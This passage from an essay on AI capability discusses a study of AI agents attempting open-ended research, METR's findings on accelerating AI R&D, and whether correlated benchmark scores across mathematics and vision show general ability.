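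Broad real-world capability, as defined at the start, is what an agent can do now. An excellent AI researcher without access to cows, chips or vets might gain that capability later but does not have it yet.

Whether agents can do the research is also in dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credit. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored them two and one out of six, and clearly rejected both.

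The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had chosen, but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its money unspent. The agents had AI reviewers criticise their drafts. These reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later, and the agents responded by adding caveats. An agent running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

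Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Neither model was among the strongest by the end of the year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cite the study as evidence of a chasm, but they also helped write it, so it isn't independent support. Even so, choosing a worthwhile question and noticing that an approach has failed are a large part of research, and no automatic checker can score either.

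By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

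The two findings are more compatible than they seem. If agents did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the laboratory would work twice as fast. People could still choose every question and judge every result. Doubling the speed of research would matter enormously for the world, but agents that can't do AI research alone could help achieve it, so it doesn't test what an agent with general competence in AI research could do.

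### Why the scores rise together

Some people would argue from statistics rather than mechanism. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 2023 David Ilić analysed scores from more than a thousand language models and found that a single common factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Epoch AI later found that scores are well correlated even between benchmarks on different subjects. On this view, a high score in mathematics is a sign of general ability, regardless of which abilities mathematics itself requires.

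*Humanity's First Exam* found a strong pattern of this kind. Across the 18 models, the correlation between strict scores on mathematics and procedures and strict scores on vision is about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But an individual model's scores in the two areas can still be far apart, so a high score in one doesn't guarantee a high score in the other.

| Model | Mathematics and procedures | Vision |
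|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 86.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 26.1% |

Language models' scores in mathematics and vision would rise together even if neither ability contributed to the other, because newer and larger models have had more computing power, more text and more pictures. Their makers also train them on every kind of task that customers and benchmarks care about. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet read better because they are older.

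One way to check is to compare models of about the same generation. Among the eight models that ranked fifth to twelfth on the exam overall, the correlation between mathematics and vision drops to about 0.37. The sample is small, and narrowing the range of scores nearly always weakens a correlation. But this comparison matters to someone choosing between two current models, for whom a higher mathematics score is poor evidence of better performance on vision.

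The models are also too similar to count as independent evidence. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that two leading models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually did well or badly on the same experiments. The paper attributes this mainly to shared limitations. Models trained on much the same text by much the same methods provide far less evidence about how abilities must go together than their number suggests.

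The correlation is still useful to people choosing among mainstream language models, because a new model that does very well in mathematics will probably do better than last year's models at most other things. This inference depends on the population the model comes from, just as it did for chess players in 1940. If the sample included Stockfish, AlphaTensor and Amber Eye, some of the best scores on single tests would belong to systems that score zero on all the others.

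Testing whether learning mathematics itself produces other abilities would require training two models that differ only in how much mathematics they learned, then comparing them on unrelated subjects such as cows, contracts and wedding speeches. The experiments with noughts and crosses and Snake did this on a small scale for games. Nobody has published such an experiment at the scale of the models that proved the Riemann hypothesis, and it would be very expensive.
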